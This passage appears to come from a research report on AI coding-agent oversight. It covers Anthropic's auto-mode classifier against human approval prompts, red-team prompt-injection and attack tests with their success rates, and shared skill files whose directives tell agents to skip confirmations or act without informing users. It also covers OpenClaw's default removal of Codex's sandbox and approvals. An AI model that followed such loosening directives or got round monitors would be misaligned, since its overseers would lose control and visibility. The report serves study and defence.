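The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is less clear how far it carries over to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, and may have assumed that nothing bad could happen in a study. But they may also have been more alert than usual because someone was watching. The commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to what the agent was doing, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch. The actions it missed in March were harder because they grew out of something the user had asked for. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Users' experience suggests that false alarms are tolerable. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, and some of those blocks were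 presumably correct.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because they run longer, the same amount of harm would make up a smaller share.

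Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, but that average includes attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended to attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Because Apollo built these attacks to find weaknesses, the 7% does not predict a miss rate in normal use.

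A second company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access mode, so Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, and the test used a custom browser connection without either company's own browser protections. In bypass mode, which has no classifier, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. Almost all their resistance therefore came from the model itself, which a user keeps after turning the prompts off. How much protection a firm loses by dropping the automated check depends on its model, and a firm running an older or weaker one cannot assume the same resistance.

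### How supervision changes with experience

Those tests compare the classifier with people who answer prompts, but many people supervise an agent in other ways. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's study from February, found that experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often but also interrupted it more. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), and more experienced people interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, and concludes that rules should not require approval of every action.

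That reading is plausible, but the data also fit others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach hundreds of sessions within a few months are heavy users and may have worked differently from the start. In a sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting an agent also doesn't help once it has sent a file to the wrong place. Watching can replace approval where mistakes are reversible, as they often are in programming, but is a poorer substitute elsewhere.

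The study's data end before the preview of auto mode, so the users who let the agent run with full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions were not imitating that feature. They had dropped the prompts before Anthropic offered them a classifier. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat after mid-January as many new users arrived. Better models do not fully explain the growth, because it was smooth and one would expect jumps after each new model. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December. These trends fit growing familiarity with the tool at least as well as imitation.

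At least one firm also came up with the safeguard by itself. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who was tired of approving commands. Before auto mode existed, he had begun building a similar system that sent each action to a small model, let the routine 90% through and passed anything sensitive to a person. Nuro is a technology company with strong engineers, so the case is weak evidence about a dental clinic, but it shows that a firm can want both fewer approval prompts and a safeguard.

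Making auto mode the default also means that beginners start with the classifier. In the February study, they started with approvals and loosened them as they learned what the agent tended to get wrong. The Apple news site 9to5Mac said the new default was probably right for experienced users, but that people should build up some trust in coding agents before relying on it. It is not yet clear whether people who have never approved actions one by one will learn when to interrupt the agent.

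### What a copier loses

The tester experiment allows a rough calculation. Take the 1,053 dangerous commands and count how many would run under each arrangement.

| Check on the agent | Commands that run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (bypass mode) | 1,053 | 100% |
| Permission prompts, as the testers answered them | 910 | 86% |
| The classifier | 116 | 11% |
| Prompts and classifier, if either can block | 110 | 10% |

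A firm that removes the prompts without adding the classifier lets through about nine times as many dangerous commands as the lab's arrangement does (1,053 ÷ 116), but only about 16% more than the tired human review it gave up (1,053 ÷ 910). Premise 4 concerns the second comparison, because it is about what the firm would otherwise have done. If the firm's reviewers were approving by habit, removing the prompts alone makes things a little worse. The ninefold gap measures the protection the firm would have gained by adding the classifier.

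The result depends heavily on how good the reviewer was. If a reviewer catches a share c of dangerous commands, removing the review multiplies the number that run by 1/(1 − c). The multiplier is 1.16 for the average tester, who caught 13.6%, and 1.05 late in a long session, when the catch rate had dropped to about 5%. It is 2 for a reviewer who catches half and 20 for one who catches 95%. A reviewer has to catch about 89% to match the classifier in this experiment. One who catches more loses some safety by switching to auto mode and much more by switching to bypass mode.

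Some reviewers are like this, at least for particular work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and verifies each action by hand. A small firm whose only engineer reads every command that touches the customer database may have a far higher c than the testers did, and premise 4 would then hold strongly for that firm.

Real projects differ from the experiment in other ways. A developer knows which server holds the live data, and may spot a subtly wrong command that neither a paid tester nor the classifier would recognise. But real dangerous commands are rare and often look sensible, so a developer who has approved two hundred harmless ones may do no better than the testers. The count also gives every command equal weight, although deleting one customer database matters more than losing many scratch files. It also leaves out a further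 effect of permission prompts, which is that they keep a person near the screen who may notice that the whole task is going wrong.

The risk also depends on how much people use the agent, because more work gives it more chances to attempt something dangerous. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default, and some users now start jobs that run all night. On the experiment's figures, if a firm switches from habitual approval to auto mode, dangerous attempts would have to increase almost eightfold (910 ÷ 116) for as many to get through as before. Bypass mode has no such margin. If switching to it leads a firm to triple its use of the agent, and dangerous attempts triple too, about three and a half times as many will run as before.

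Human review is the wrong baseline for some firms. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in bypass mode before the August change, so they had no human review to replace. If a firm would not otherwise have used an agent, none of the agent's dangerous commands would have run, so the 16% understates the harm. Claude Code's default now includes the classifier, so a firm has to choose bypass mode deliberately, but an agent from another supplier may start with fewer protections.

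## The spread of oversight instructions in shared agent files

Permission settings usually stay on one person's computer, so outsiders can't tell who loosened them or whose example that person followed. But programmers also steer agents with files of written instructions, and they publish millions of these files along with their code. People often copy the files word for word, so researchers can trace an instruction from one project to another.

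### Skills and standing instructions

Programmers can put a project's conventions in a file of standing instructions, which an agent loads whenever it works on that project. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and several other agents read AGENTS.md. An agent skill covers a single kind of task, such as publishing a new release. It is a folder containing a SKILL.md file and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill, and loads the full instructions when a task seems to match.

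Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 as an open specification that any company's agent can support. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 there were about 3.8 million skill files in 282,200 public repositories (shared project folders) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Ordinary software has package managers, which record where each component came from and deliver updates. Skills have no central equivalent, so people mostly copy a skill's folder, and 50.5% of the files were byte-for-byte copies of another file. Directories such as skills.sh, run by the web company Vercel, also let people install a skill with one command.

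### Counting instructions that loosen oversight

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026), the most direct study of copying so far, examined 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from the GitSkills collection. It looked for oversight-loosening directives, instructions that reduce human control over what the agent does. Such a directive might let the agent act without asking, skip a safeguard, leave actions unreported, or carry on where it would otherwise stop. A tightening directive preserves or adds human control.

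A keyword search cannot distinguish permissions from prohibitions, because the same phrase about publishing without approval can appear in a list of steps or in a list of things the agent must never do. Sanko and Tian therefore used 36 search patterns only to find candidates, which produced 1.37 million sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code. They then classified each candidate by whether it instructs the agent about human oversight or merely mentions it, whether it leaves people with more or less control, and what kind of oversight it affects. For instructions that loosen oversight, they also recorded any limiting conditions.

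Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 candidates by hand, and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, independently labelled 1,000 of them. On the final test set of 400, the two reached a kappa of 0.82 for the basic label, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but a person and a model may agree for different reasons than two people would, and Sanko settled every disagreement alone.

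An automated detector trained on the other labelled candidates classified the rest. On the test set, 70% of its loosening flags were correct, and it found 61% of the loosening directives. It detected at least one loosening directive in 5.8% of the skills, or about 88,000, and at least one tightening directive in 16.9%. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of loosening directives applied unconditionally. The others applied only in certain circumstances, such as during automated test runs or when the user had already authorised the action.

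The true share is probably well above 5.8%. From a check of 250 random skills, Sanko and Tian estimate that the search patterns find only about 32% of directives that loosen oversight (plausible range 14% to 75%). We can't simply triple the 5.8%, because some of the missed directives are in skills already counted. The patterns find an even smaller share of directives that tighten oversight, about 16%, so these probably outnumber the loosening ones by more than the 2.7 to 1 in the hand-labelled sample.

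However, many of the loosening directives may matter little. The largest group, at 33.9%, is command options that suppress a program's own questions or checks, such as an installer's request for confirmation. Programmers were putting these options in installation scripts decades before AI agents existed, so the practice did not start at the frontier labs. If Claude Code is set to ask for manual approval, the user would normally still be asked to approve the command as a whole. Another 27.4% of the directives let the agent go ahead without the user's confirmation, and 16.0% tell it to keep working, in some cases only after a failed test.

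Among directives that loosen oversight in the 500 most-copied candidates, the most common instruction is to act without informing the user. It makes up 22.6% of these directives, weighted by the number of skills in which they appear, compared with 4.5% in the broader sample. Experienced users often watch the agent and interrupt it instead of approving each step, but that doesn't work for actions they aren't told about.

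### Loosening in skills that can do more damage

A skipped confirmation matters more when an agent installs software than when it formats a document. Sanko and Tian therefore compared 512,876 skills in which the search patterns found at least one candidate, adjusting for each skill's length and amount of oversight language. The table gives some of their results as odds ratios. With an odds ratio of 1.82, a skill's 15% chance of containing a loosening directive would rise to about 24%.

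| What the skill involves | Skills with loosening, with and without this feature | Odds ratio, loosening | Odds ratio, tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shell code | 24.8% and 11.1% | 1.82 | 0.95 (no clear difference) |
| Installing packages | 29.7% and 14.7% | 1.82 | 0.59 |
| Administrator commands | 38.8% and 16.7% | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| Running a download immediately | 40.6% and 16.9% | 1.31 | 0.77 |
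| Changing a project's version history | 32.4% and 15.3% | 1.09 | 2.01 |
| Handling passwords or other secrets | 19.1% and 15.6% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Skills that run shell code or install packages are more likely to loosen oversight, and their authors don't compensate with more tightening. Part of this pattern is almost automatic, because only a skill that runs an installer can include an option to suppress the installer's questions. However, authors seem to take care over some familiar dangers. They write far more tightening directives into skills that change a project's version history, where a mistake can overwrite colleagues' work, and fewer loosening directives into skills that handle secrets.

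About 12,500 skills, or 0.8% of the total, combine a loosening directive with administrator commands, destructive commands or commands that run downloaded code immediately. An organisation that scans skills for security problems may still miss loosening directives. Sanko and Tian tested scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and the best set-up caught 46% of these directives. Only 27% of its flags were correct, and nearly a quarter were on directives that tighten oversight. The scanners look for malicious or vulnerable skills, whereas most loosening directives are conveniences that work as intended. When Sanko and Tian gave their definition of loosening to the language model the scanners use, it caught 61% of loosening directives, and 71% of its flags were correct.

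### How the text spreads

Skills that loosen oversight make up 5.8% of distinct skills and 5.4% of all copies (a ratio of 0.94 before rounding), so people don't copy them preferentially. The share of skills that tighten oversight falls more, from 16.9% to 14.4% (a ratio of 0.85), so the balance shifts slightly towards loosening as skills spread. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used a broader measure of risk, which covers skills that include executable files, approve tools in advance or contain risky instructions. These skills also reached fewer repositories than they would have if risk made no difference to copying.

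A small number of sources nevertheless account for much of the loosening text. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families. Among the families with any loosening directives, 2.4% hold half of the copies that contain such a directive. Individual directives are even more concentrated, with 960 of the 86,048 distinct loosening directives (1.1%) accounting for half of all occurrences.

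People who edit a skill rarely change its oversight instructions. In 93.4% of edited copies, the oversight directives matched those in the earliest known version, though some of those skills presumably had no oversight text to change, which would inflate the figure. When people did change the directives, those that loosened oversight made up almost the same share of additions (20.3%) as of removals (20.2%). Comparing each copy with the most-copied version instead of the earliest shows a small shift towards loosening, which was statistically significant in two of five analyses. The most frequent changes came from new releases by the skills' publishers. Some of these made the agent save changes to the project's history automatically, and others removed a point at which it had to consult the user.

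Other researchers also find that people leave these instructions unchanged. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, matched 3,709 skills in working projects to their originals on skills.sh, and 70.3% were nearly verbatim copies. Among the software-engineering skills in that group, 53% received no change after adoption. Of the adaptations people made when adopting a skill, only 1.6% affected how the agent deals with its user, including when it asks for consent. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, studied only modified versions of published skills, and found that 14.6% added a strict rule and 9.2% relaxed one. Those rules cover many subjects besides oversight, but the result doesn't suggest that adopters generally remove restrictions.

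Many adopters may not know about the text that loosens oversight. Seddik reconstructed 2.19 million adoptions of skills from the edit histories of public projects and found that people copy whole catalogues far more often than they pick single skills. Someone who adds a hundred skills at once has probably not read them all, and so can take on looser oversight without choosing it. Admiration for the labs or impatience with prompts may not explain such cases.

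Copies seldom change when the original does. According to Seddik, only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit. Sanko and Tian point out that editing the 100 families with the most loosening would cover almost a quarter of all copies of skills that loosen oversight, but most existing copies would not receive the correction. The edits would mainly protect future adopters.

### Who publishes the most-copied skills

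People almost certainly copied these files from one another, since language models working separately are unlikely to produce millions of byte-identical files. The order of adoption also points to copying. An installation program had recorded the source of 1,534 skill folders, and in Seddik's reconstruction the source had the skill first in 99.1% of those cases. However, Premise 2 requires that the practice came from frontier labs, and Sanko and Tian don't identify who wrote the most-copied loosening directives.

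Wu and colleagues provide the best available list of popular publishers. In April 2026 they searched GitHub for collections of skills with at least 20,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 2,000 forks (linked copies of a whole repository), and kept six collections.

| Collection | Publisher | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| everything-claude-code | Individual developer | 26,239 |
| superpowers | Individual developer | 15,025 |
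| skills | Anthropic | 14,697 |
| awesome-claude-skills | Composio, a software company | 6,186 |
| skills | Matt Pocock, an individual developer | 2,764 |
| agent-skills | Vercel | 2,353 |

Anthropic, the only frontier lab on the list, accounts for about 22% of the forks. About nine in ten forks had no activity beyond the first five minutes, so most show no sign of use. Of the modified versions Wu and colleagues analysed, 62% came from superpowers and 18% from Anthropic's collection.

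Other publishers also rank ahead of Anthropic by installation count. On skills.sh in January 2026, Vercel's two most popular skills had 46,300 and 35,200 installs, while Anthropic's leading skill was fourth with 13,000. By May, a Microsoft collection for its Azure cloud service had 2.5 million installs in total, according to a later version of the rankings. The rankings count only installs made with the site's own tool, which may favour Vercel, the site's owner. Microsoft is also an example of a well-equipped publisher that is not a frontier lab.

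Seddik found that a repository's stars barely predict whether others copy it, and that most of the important sources without stars are ordinary projects. Seddik's method doesn't identify authors either. Its result matched the recorded source in only 26.7% of the 1,534 checked cases, because it tends to select a large catalogue that already held the same skills.

The other tests for influence don't settle the matter. Destefanis and colleagues collected their data in July 2026, before auto mode became Claude Code's default in August, so the instructions in their data that loosen oversight cannot be a response to that change. They could still reflect the preview Anthropic released in March, or what lab engineers had told people about their own habits. Wu and colleagues found that the notes programmers attach to their edits usually describe the change and not the need behind it, so stated reasons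 are scarce. If a lab reversed a practice, that would also reveal little, because most copies would stay the same whether or not their owners cared what the lab did.

Anthropic created the format and publishes one of the leading collections, so a lab clearly influenced how people package instructions for agents, but this isn't evidence that it led them to loosen oversight. Since 960 directives account for half of all occurrences, a small team could trace each to its earliest known repository and check who owns it. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) has assembled edit histories for 84,200 skills, which could help date the directives.

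### Why a written rule is weaker than an enforced one

Claude Code enforces a user's permission rules (allow, ask or deny) whatever the model decides. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in CLAUDE.md affect what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code permits. For example, Claude Code blocks the command that uploads code to a shared server if a developer has denied it in the permission rules. If the developer only writes in CLAUDE.md that the agent must not upload code, the model may still do so because it overlooks the line in a long file, misjudges whether the line applies, or follows hostile text that contradicts it.

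A loosening directive in a copied skill can cancel a check that existed only as a written instruction, such as a request to consult the user before each release. It cannot turn off a permission prompt or the auto mode classifier, though it may lead the agent to choose a command that the rules don't cover. The skill format also has an optional field where an author can list tools for the agent to use without asking, and some harnesses act on it. Gao and colleagues found this field in 15% of the skills from skills.sh and 12% of those in working projects. The field is not necessarily dangerous, since the listed tools may be harmless.

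*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many written security rules Claude Code could enforce. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model classified 870 of these as security rules and judged whether one of Claude Code's built-in controls could apply each rule without extra programming. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 passages.

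The share of rules with a matching control depends on how closely the two have to match. The model found a match for 16.6% of the rules, and one practitioner, using a similarly loose standard, found one for 14.3%. The estimate fell to 4.4% under the strict standard, which required the control to cover the rule's action, target, conditions and any approval it called for. These figures cover only the rules that Yan's search retrieved, about two-thirds of those in the files.

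Most of the rules fail to match because they depend on something a permission rule cannot check. A permission rule can easily block a particular command, but it can't enforce a ban on committing passwords to a project because it checks commands and file locations without inspecting the content for secrets. It also can't recognise when a new release is due, so if a developer wants the agent to publish only then, a deny rule blocks every publication and an ask rule prompts every time.

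Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only" channel because a developer who adds a security rule isn't told whether anything will enforce it. This is closer to decoupling than switching off a permission prompt is, since the rule looks like a safeguard but may not work as one. The sample is fairly relevant to less-equipped developers, as about 93% of the rules came from repositories created in 2025 or 2026 and 58% of the repositories had no stars. Yan suggests that people with little security experience are the least likely to notice that a rule may not be enforced, but did not survey developers to test this.

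Yan checked whether a suitable control existed, not whether anyone had turned it on, so these percentages don't measure how many developers are protected. Even the 4.4% may include rules that nothing enforced. The study could also miss some enforcement, because a team might scan for passwords with separate software, or require a colleague's approval on the server before code goes live, and neither would appear in CLAUDE.md. The study therefore gives premise 3 limited support. It shows that copying a project's written rules would usually not copy the means of enforcing them, but it doesn't show that the adopters lack enforcement.

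The figures also leave out auto mode. Yan fixed the list of controls on August 13, the day before auto mode became the default on several plans, and excluded checks that rely on a model's judgement. The auto mode classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, so it can apply some rules that no permission setting can express, such as one that reserves certain decisions for the user. It does make mistakes.

Fixed controls also have gaps. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of a command, so a rule against one form may miss another that does the same thing. Anthropic's documentation therefore recommends a sandbox to enforce limits on file and network access that must hold however the agent writes a command.

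It is less clear how much written instructions change what agents do. Sanko and Tian measured only the text of skills, without running any agents. Yan cites earlier work in which removing one sentence about the scope of a task raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared coding agents with and without a page of written rules. The agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary in only five of 90 runs, three without the rules and two with them, which is too few to show whether the rules helped.

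## Open-source agents and their commercial versions

Skill files show that people copy one another's instructions, but they rarely show who first decided to loosen an agent's oversight. The history of OpenClaw is better documented. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that lets an AI model operate a person's computer in response to messages sent through apps such as WhatsApp. One developer started it as a hobby. It became very popular within weeks, and several Chinese technology companies then offered versions to people with little technical skill.

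### How OpenClaw began and spread

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had earlier founded a PDF software company, began OpenClaw in November 2025. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, describe the first version as a Mac program that took instructions over WhatsApp and used Anthropic's Claude as its model. In his announcement on the OpenClaw website, Steinberger says that the original name, Clawd, was a pun on Claude, and that Anthropic's legal team asked for a different one. The project was renamed Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw two days later.

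By then OpenClaw had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, and its site had drawn two million visitors in one week. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars and 600 contributors in mid-February. On March 3 it passed React, a widely used tool for building websites, to become GitHub's most-starred software project, with 250,829 stars. Li and colleagues attribute the next surge to China, where traffic to the project rose more than fourteenfold in a month. They put the total at over 360,000 stars by late April.

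Downloads are a better measure of use than stars. An Openclaw Newsletter from late February reports 1.27 million downloads a week for the main package, but that figure includes updates and automated installations. Neither downloads nor stars measure how many people rely on the agent. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reports that interest had cooled substantially by the end of August from a peak in March.

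### Influence in both directions

OpenClaw took a good deal from the labs. It began with a lab's model and loads instructions from SKILL.md and CLAUDE.md files, both of which Anthropic introduced. But its approach to supervision has at least one source outside the labs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) shows that OpenClaw runs its model through Pi, a programming agent by the developer Mario Zechner.

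In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) writes that he used Claude Code for most of his work and preferred it when it was simpler. His own coding agent, Pi, runs commands without asking for approval. According to ZenML's *Building Pi*, Zechner argues that approval prompts tire users, who then either turn them off or approve actions without reading them. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, he calls other agents' security measures "mostly security theater".

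Zechner published this in November 2025, almost four months before Anthropic previewed auto mode. Claude Code still asked for approval by default, and he had seen that safeguard at work and rejected it. Claude Code could already run unsupervised in bypass mode, which Anthropic considered unsafe in most situations, but Zechner made running unsupervised his agent's default. Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers supports his view of approval prompts, but the classifier's much higher catch rate suggests he was wrong to dismiss security measures more broadly.

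OpenAI then hired Steinberger, the hobbyist who developed OpenClaw, on February 15 and promised to support OpenClaw as an open-source project run by a foundation (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger*). Steinberger said in a statement quoted in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* that OpenAI was already sponsoring the project. The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected Steinberger's work to quickly become a core part of the company's products.

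This runs opposite to the direction of copying assumed in premise 2, but it doesn't show that OpenAI adopted OpenClaw's loose settings. In a blog post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger wrote that he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", and that this would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

### What the agents do by default

OpenClaw can ask for approval, but by default it doesn't. The current version of its *Exec approvals* page lists the default for commands on the user's own machine as "full", with prompts "off". An April 2026 copy of the page describes this as "now the default host behavior", which suggests the default was once stricter. If the change came in March or April, it was close to Anthropic's preview of auto mode, so the timing doesn't rule out some influence from the labs on this setting.

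According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page from May, isolation was also optional, and the agent's tools ran directly on the user's machine unless the user enabled the sandbox. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that people could give OpenClaw more authority than they realise.

OpenClaw can also run a lab's agent in place of its own. When it runs OpenAI's Codex on the user's machine, it turns off Codex's approval requests and sandbox by default. According to OpenClaw's documentation, unattended work would otherwise stop at prompts "that nobody is around to answer". With Claude Code, OpenClaw's own settings determine which commands may run.

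The table compares the default arrangements.

| Set-up | Commands | Isolation | Automated check in place of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most run if the classifier allows them | None required; sandbox optional | On for most users |
| Codex | Run inside the sandbox; anything further needs approval | One folder and no network access | Optional |
| OpenClaw | Run without prompts | Sandbox off (May 2026) | Optional |
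| Codex run by OpenClaw | Run without prompts | Codex's sandbox removed | Optional |
| Pi | Run without prompts | Left to the user | None |

Codex run by OpenClaw is the clearest example so far of premise 3. The user gets a frontier lab's agent with the lab's two main protections switched off, perhaps without knowing they existed. But the stated reason for switching them off is unrelated to imitating OpenAI. OpenClaw works in the background and restarts itself to continue tasks, so it needs some way to proceed when its user is asleep.

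An automated reviewer would meet that need, and OpenClaw now has one. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes an optional auto mode in which commands on an approved list run immediately and a reviewer checks most others. The reviewer can allow a command once, refuse it with a reason, or ask a person. After three refusals in a row, it passes the decision to a person. For Codex sessions, the same setting turns on OpenAI's Auto-review and restores the sandbox.

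The labs' influence is therefore easier to see in OpenClaw's safeguard than in its loose default. The documentation names the lab's reviewer and connects to it directly. The limit of three refusals also appears in Claude Code and Codex, though three is an obvious number to choose. OpenClaw copied the automated check but left it off by default, so only users who know about it can benefit.

An organisation can limit the damage without relying on each user. If an administrator's Codex configuration forbids running without approval, OpenClaw automatically switches to reviewed permissions. Similarly, Anthropic says that a rule denying a command in Claude Code still applies in bypass mode. Both safeguards work only if someone has already written the restriction, and small firms are less likely to have an administrator who would do so.

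Not all independent developers choose loose settings. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent that checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of permitted ones, and applies a general safety mode to the rest. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* notes that Goose, another open-source agent, also enforces approvals in its software. OpenClaw and Pi are popular unsupervised agents, but they don't represent all agents built outside the labs.

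### Versions for people with little technical skill

Installing OpenClaw originally took some knowledge of servers and command lines, but five Chinese companies soon made it easier. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' products as follows.

| Product | Company | Where it works | Selling point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoClaw | Zhipu | The user's computer | One-click installation |
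| QClaw | Tencent | The user's computer, through the messaging app WeChat | "Zero-threshold usability" |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Moonshot's cloud, or an existing OpenClaw installation | Managed hosting around the clock |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | The cloud | Deployment in ten seconds with no technical skill |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | The cloud | Ready for business use, with links to the office app Feishu |

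The founder of AI.com, an American company that bought a Super Bowl advertisement, similarly promised a version of OpenClaw with stronger security that people could use "without any technical skills". In February, Willison thought it looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a username.

In this second round of copying, companies copied OpenClaw rather than a frontier lab. These companies are also hard to describe as less-equipped, since Tencent and Volcano Engine's parent, ByteDance, are among the largest technology companies in the world, and Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax train their own models. Their customers, however, lack evaluation and monitoring, so they rely heavily on the safeguards each company built into its product.

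Some of the changes probably help. A cloud version keeps the agent away from the files on the customer's own computer, although it can still misuse any account the customer connects. Kimi's website also blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms before they reach the agent. Many copiers evidently noticed that safeguards were missing and tried to add them. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 products and projects derived from OpenClaw and found that their changes were concentrated in security, how the agent carries out tasks, and where it runs. Franzen mentions NanoClaw, an alternative inspired partly by concerns about OpenClaw's security and isolation.

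But easier installation also changes who is at risk. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) argues that non-technical users face three obstacles in turn: they don't recognise the danger, they can't find clear advice about it, and they lack the skill to follow the advice they find. A programmer who rejects OpenClaw might use Claude Code and its classifier instead, whereas someone who needs one-click installation might otherwise have used no agent at all. Premise 4 is therefore stronger for these customers, for whom the product creates a new risk, than for the engineers who had been approving prompts by habit.

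### Testing six versions

Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and the five commercial products on 205 cases in 13 categories of attack, from gathering information about a system to disrupting a business. Every product had substantial weaknesses. Attempts to gather information succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, partly because ordinary computer maintenance often involves the same actions.

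Most of the products can't be compared directly because they ran different models. QClaw, for example, used Claude Sonnet 4 and leaked passwords or other credentials in 85.71% of the relevant cases, while AutoClaw used Zhipu's GLM-4.6V and let attackers gain higher privileges in 70% of attempts. The results are relevant to customers, who get the model and harness together, but they don't show which of the two caused the failures.

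In a more informative comparison, the researchers kept OpenClaw and changed its model. No attempt to send data out succeeded with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, while 20% succeeded with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The model therefore provided some protection, as it did in Trajectory Labs' tests of Claude Code and Codex. OpenClaw lets users choose the model, so someone who picks a cheap one may lose this protection without knowing it.

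In the second comparison, the researchers kept Kimi K2.5 and changed the product.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw | KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from one computer to others on a network | 8.33% | 66.67% |
| Bringing in outside tools or other resources for an attack | 14.29% | 57.14% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the harness is the more plausible cause of the gap. They suggest that KimiClaw coordinates tools more deeply, persists better over many steps and has looser controls. If they are right, a company took an agent with few default safeguards and made it easier to exploit, at least in these respects.

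The percentages are consistent with categories of only 12 and seven cases, which would mean eight successes against one in the first row and four against one in the second. If so, a gap as large as the first would arise by chance about once in a hundred comparisons, and one as large as the second about once in four. Even the first gap is weaker evidence than that suggests, because it was picked as one of the larger differences among 13 categories.

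The explanation is also uncertain. KimiClaw passes its users' requests to OpenClaw, which does the work, so the two products share much of their harness. The difference may come from the extra tools KimiClaw adds, its settings, or the computers the researchers ran each product on. An agent can also resist an attack because it isn't capable enough to finish it. Greater persistence would make KimiClaw more useful to honest customers as well as to attackers.

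For the copying claim, the most important gap is that the researchers tested no frontier lab's agent. Without results for Claude Code or Codex on the same 205 cases, the study can't show how much protection people lose by choosing OpenClaw or one of its descendants. The researchers also don't report results with approval prompts on, the comparison premise 4 needs.

OpenClaw can also be dangerous when nobody is attacking it. Zheng and colleagues summarise an audit of the agent by Chen and colleagues, done when it was called Clawdbot. The agent passed 58.9% of the checks overall but scored zero on those for misunderstood intentions and unsafe assumptions. An attentive person reading a prompt might catch such a mistake, but OpenClaw gives nobody that opportunity by default.

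### Exposed installations and security flaws

The security journalist Brian Krebs, cited by Zheng and colleagues, reported in March that some users had left OpenClaw's administrative pages reachable from the public internet, and that hundreds of these pages were leaking keys and passwords. That is few compared with a million weekly downloads, but each page could give an outsider control of an agent with broad access to its owner's computer.

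OpenClaw's own code had many flaws too. Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 470 security advisories (notices that describe a flaw) issued between January 31 and April 15, 2026, about six a day. The advisories came in three waves.

| Period | Advisories |
|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 73 |
| February 17 to 28 | 150 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 247 |

Li and colleagues report a much lower figure for roughly the same period, just over 100 advisories on public trackers, and note that totals depend on how records are grouped. This difference is a reason not to rank products by such counts. Counts also rise when more researchers look for flaws, and OpenClaw attracted unusual attention. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the third wave partly to a better process for reporting flaws and a wider community of researchers, so part of the increase reflects improvement.

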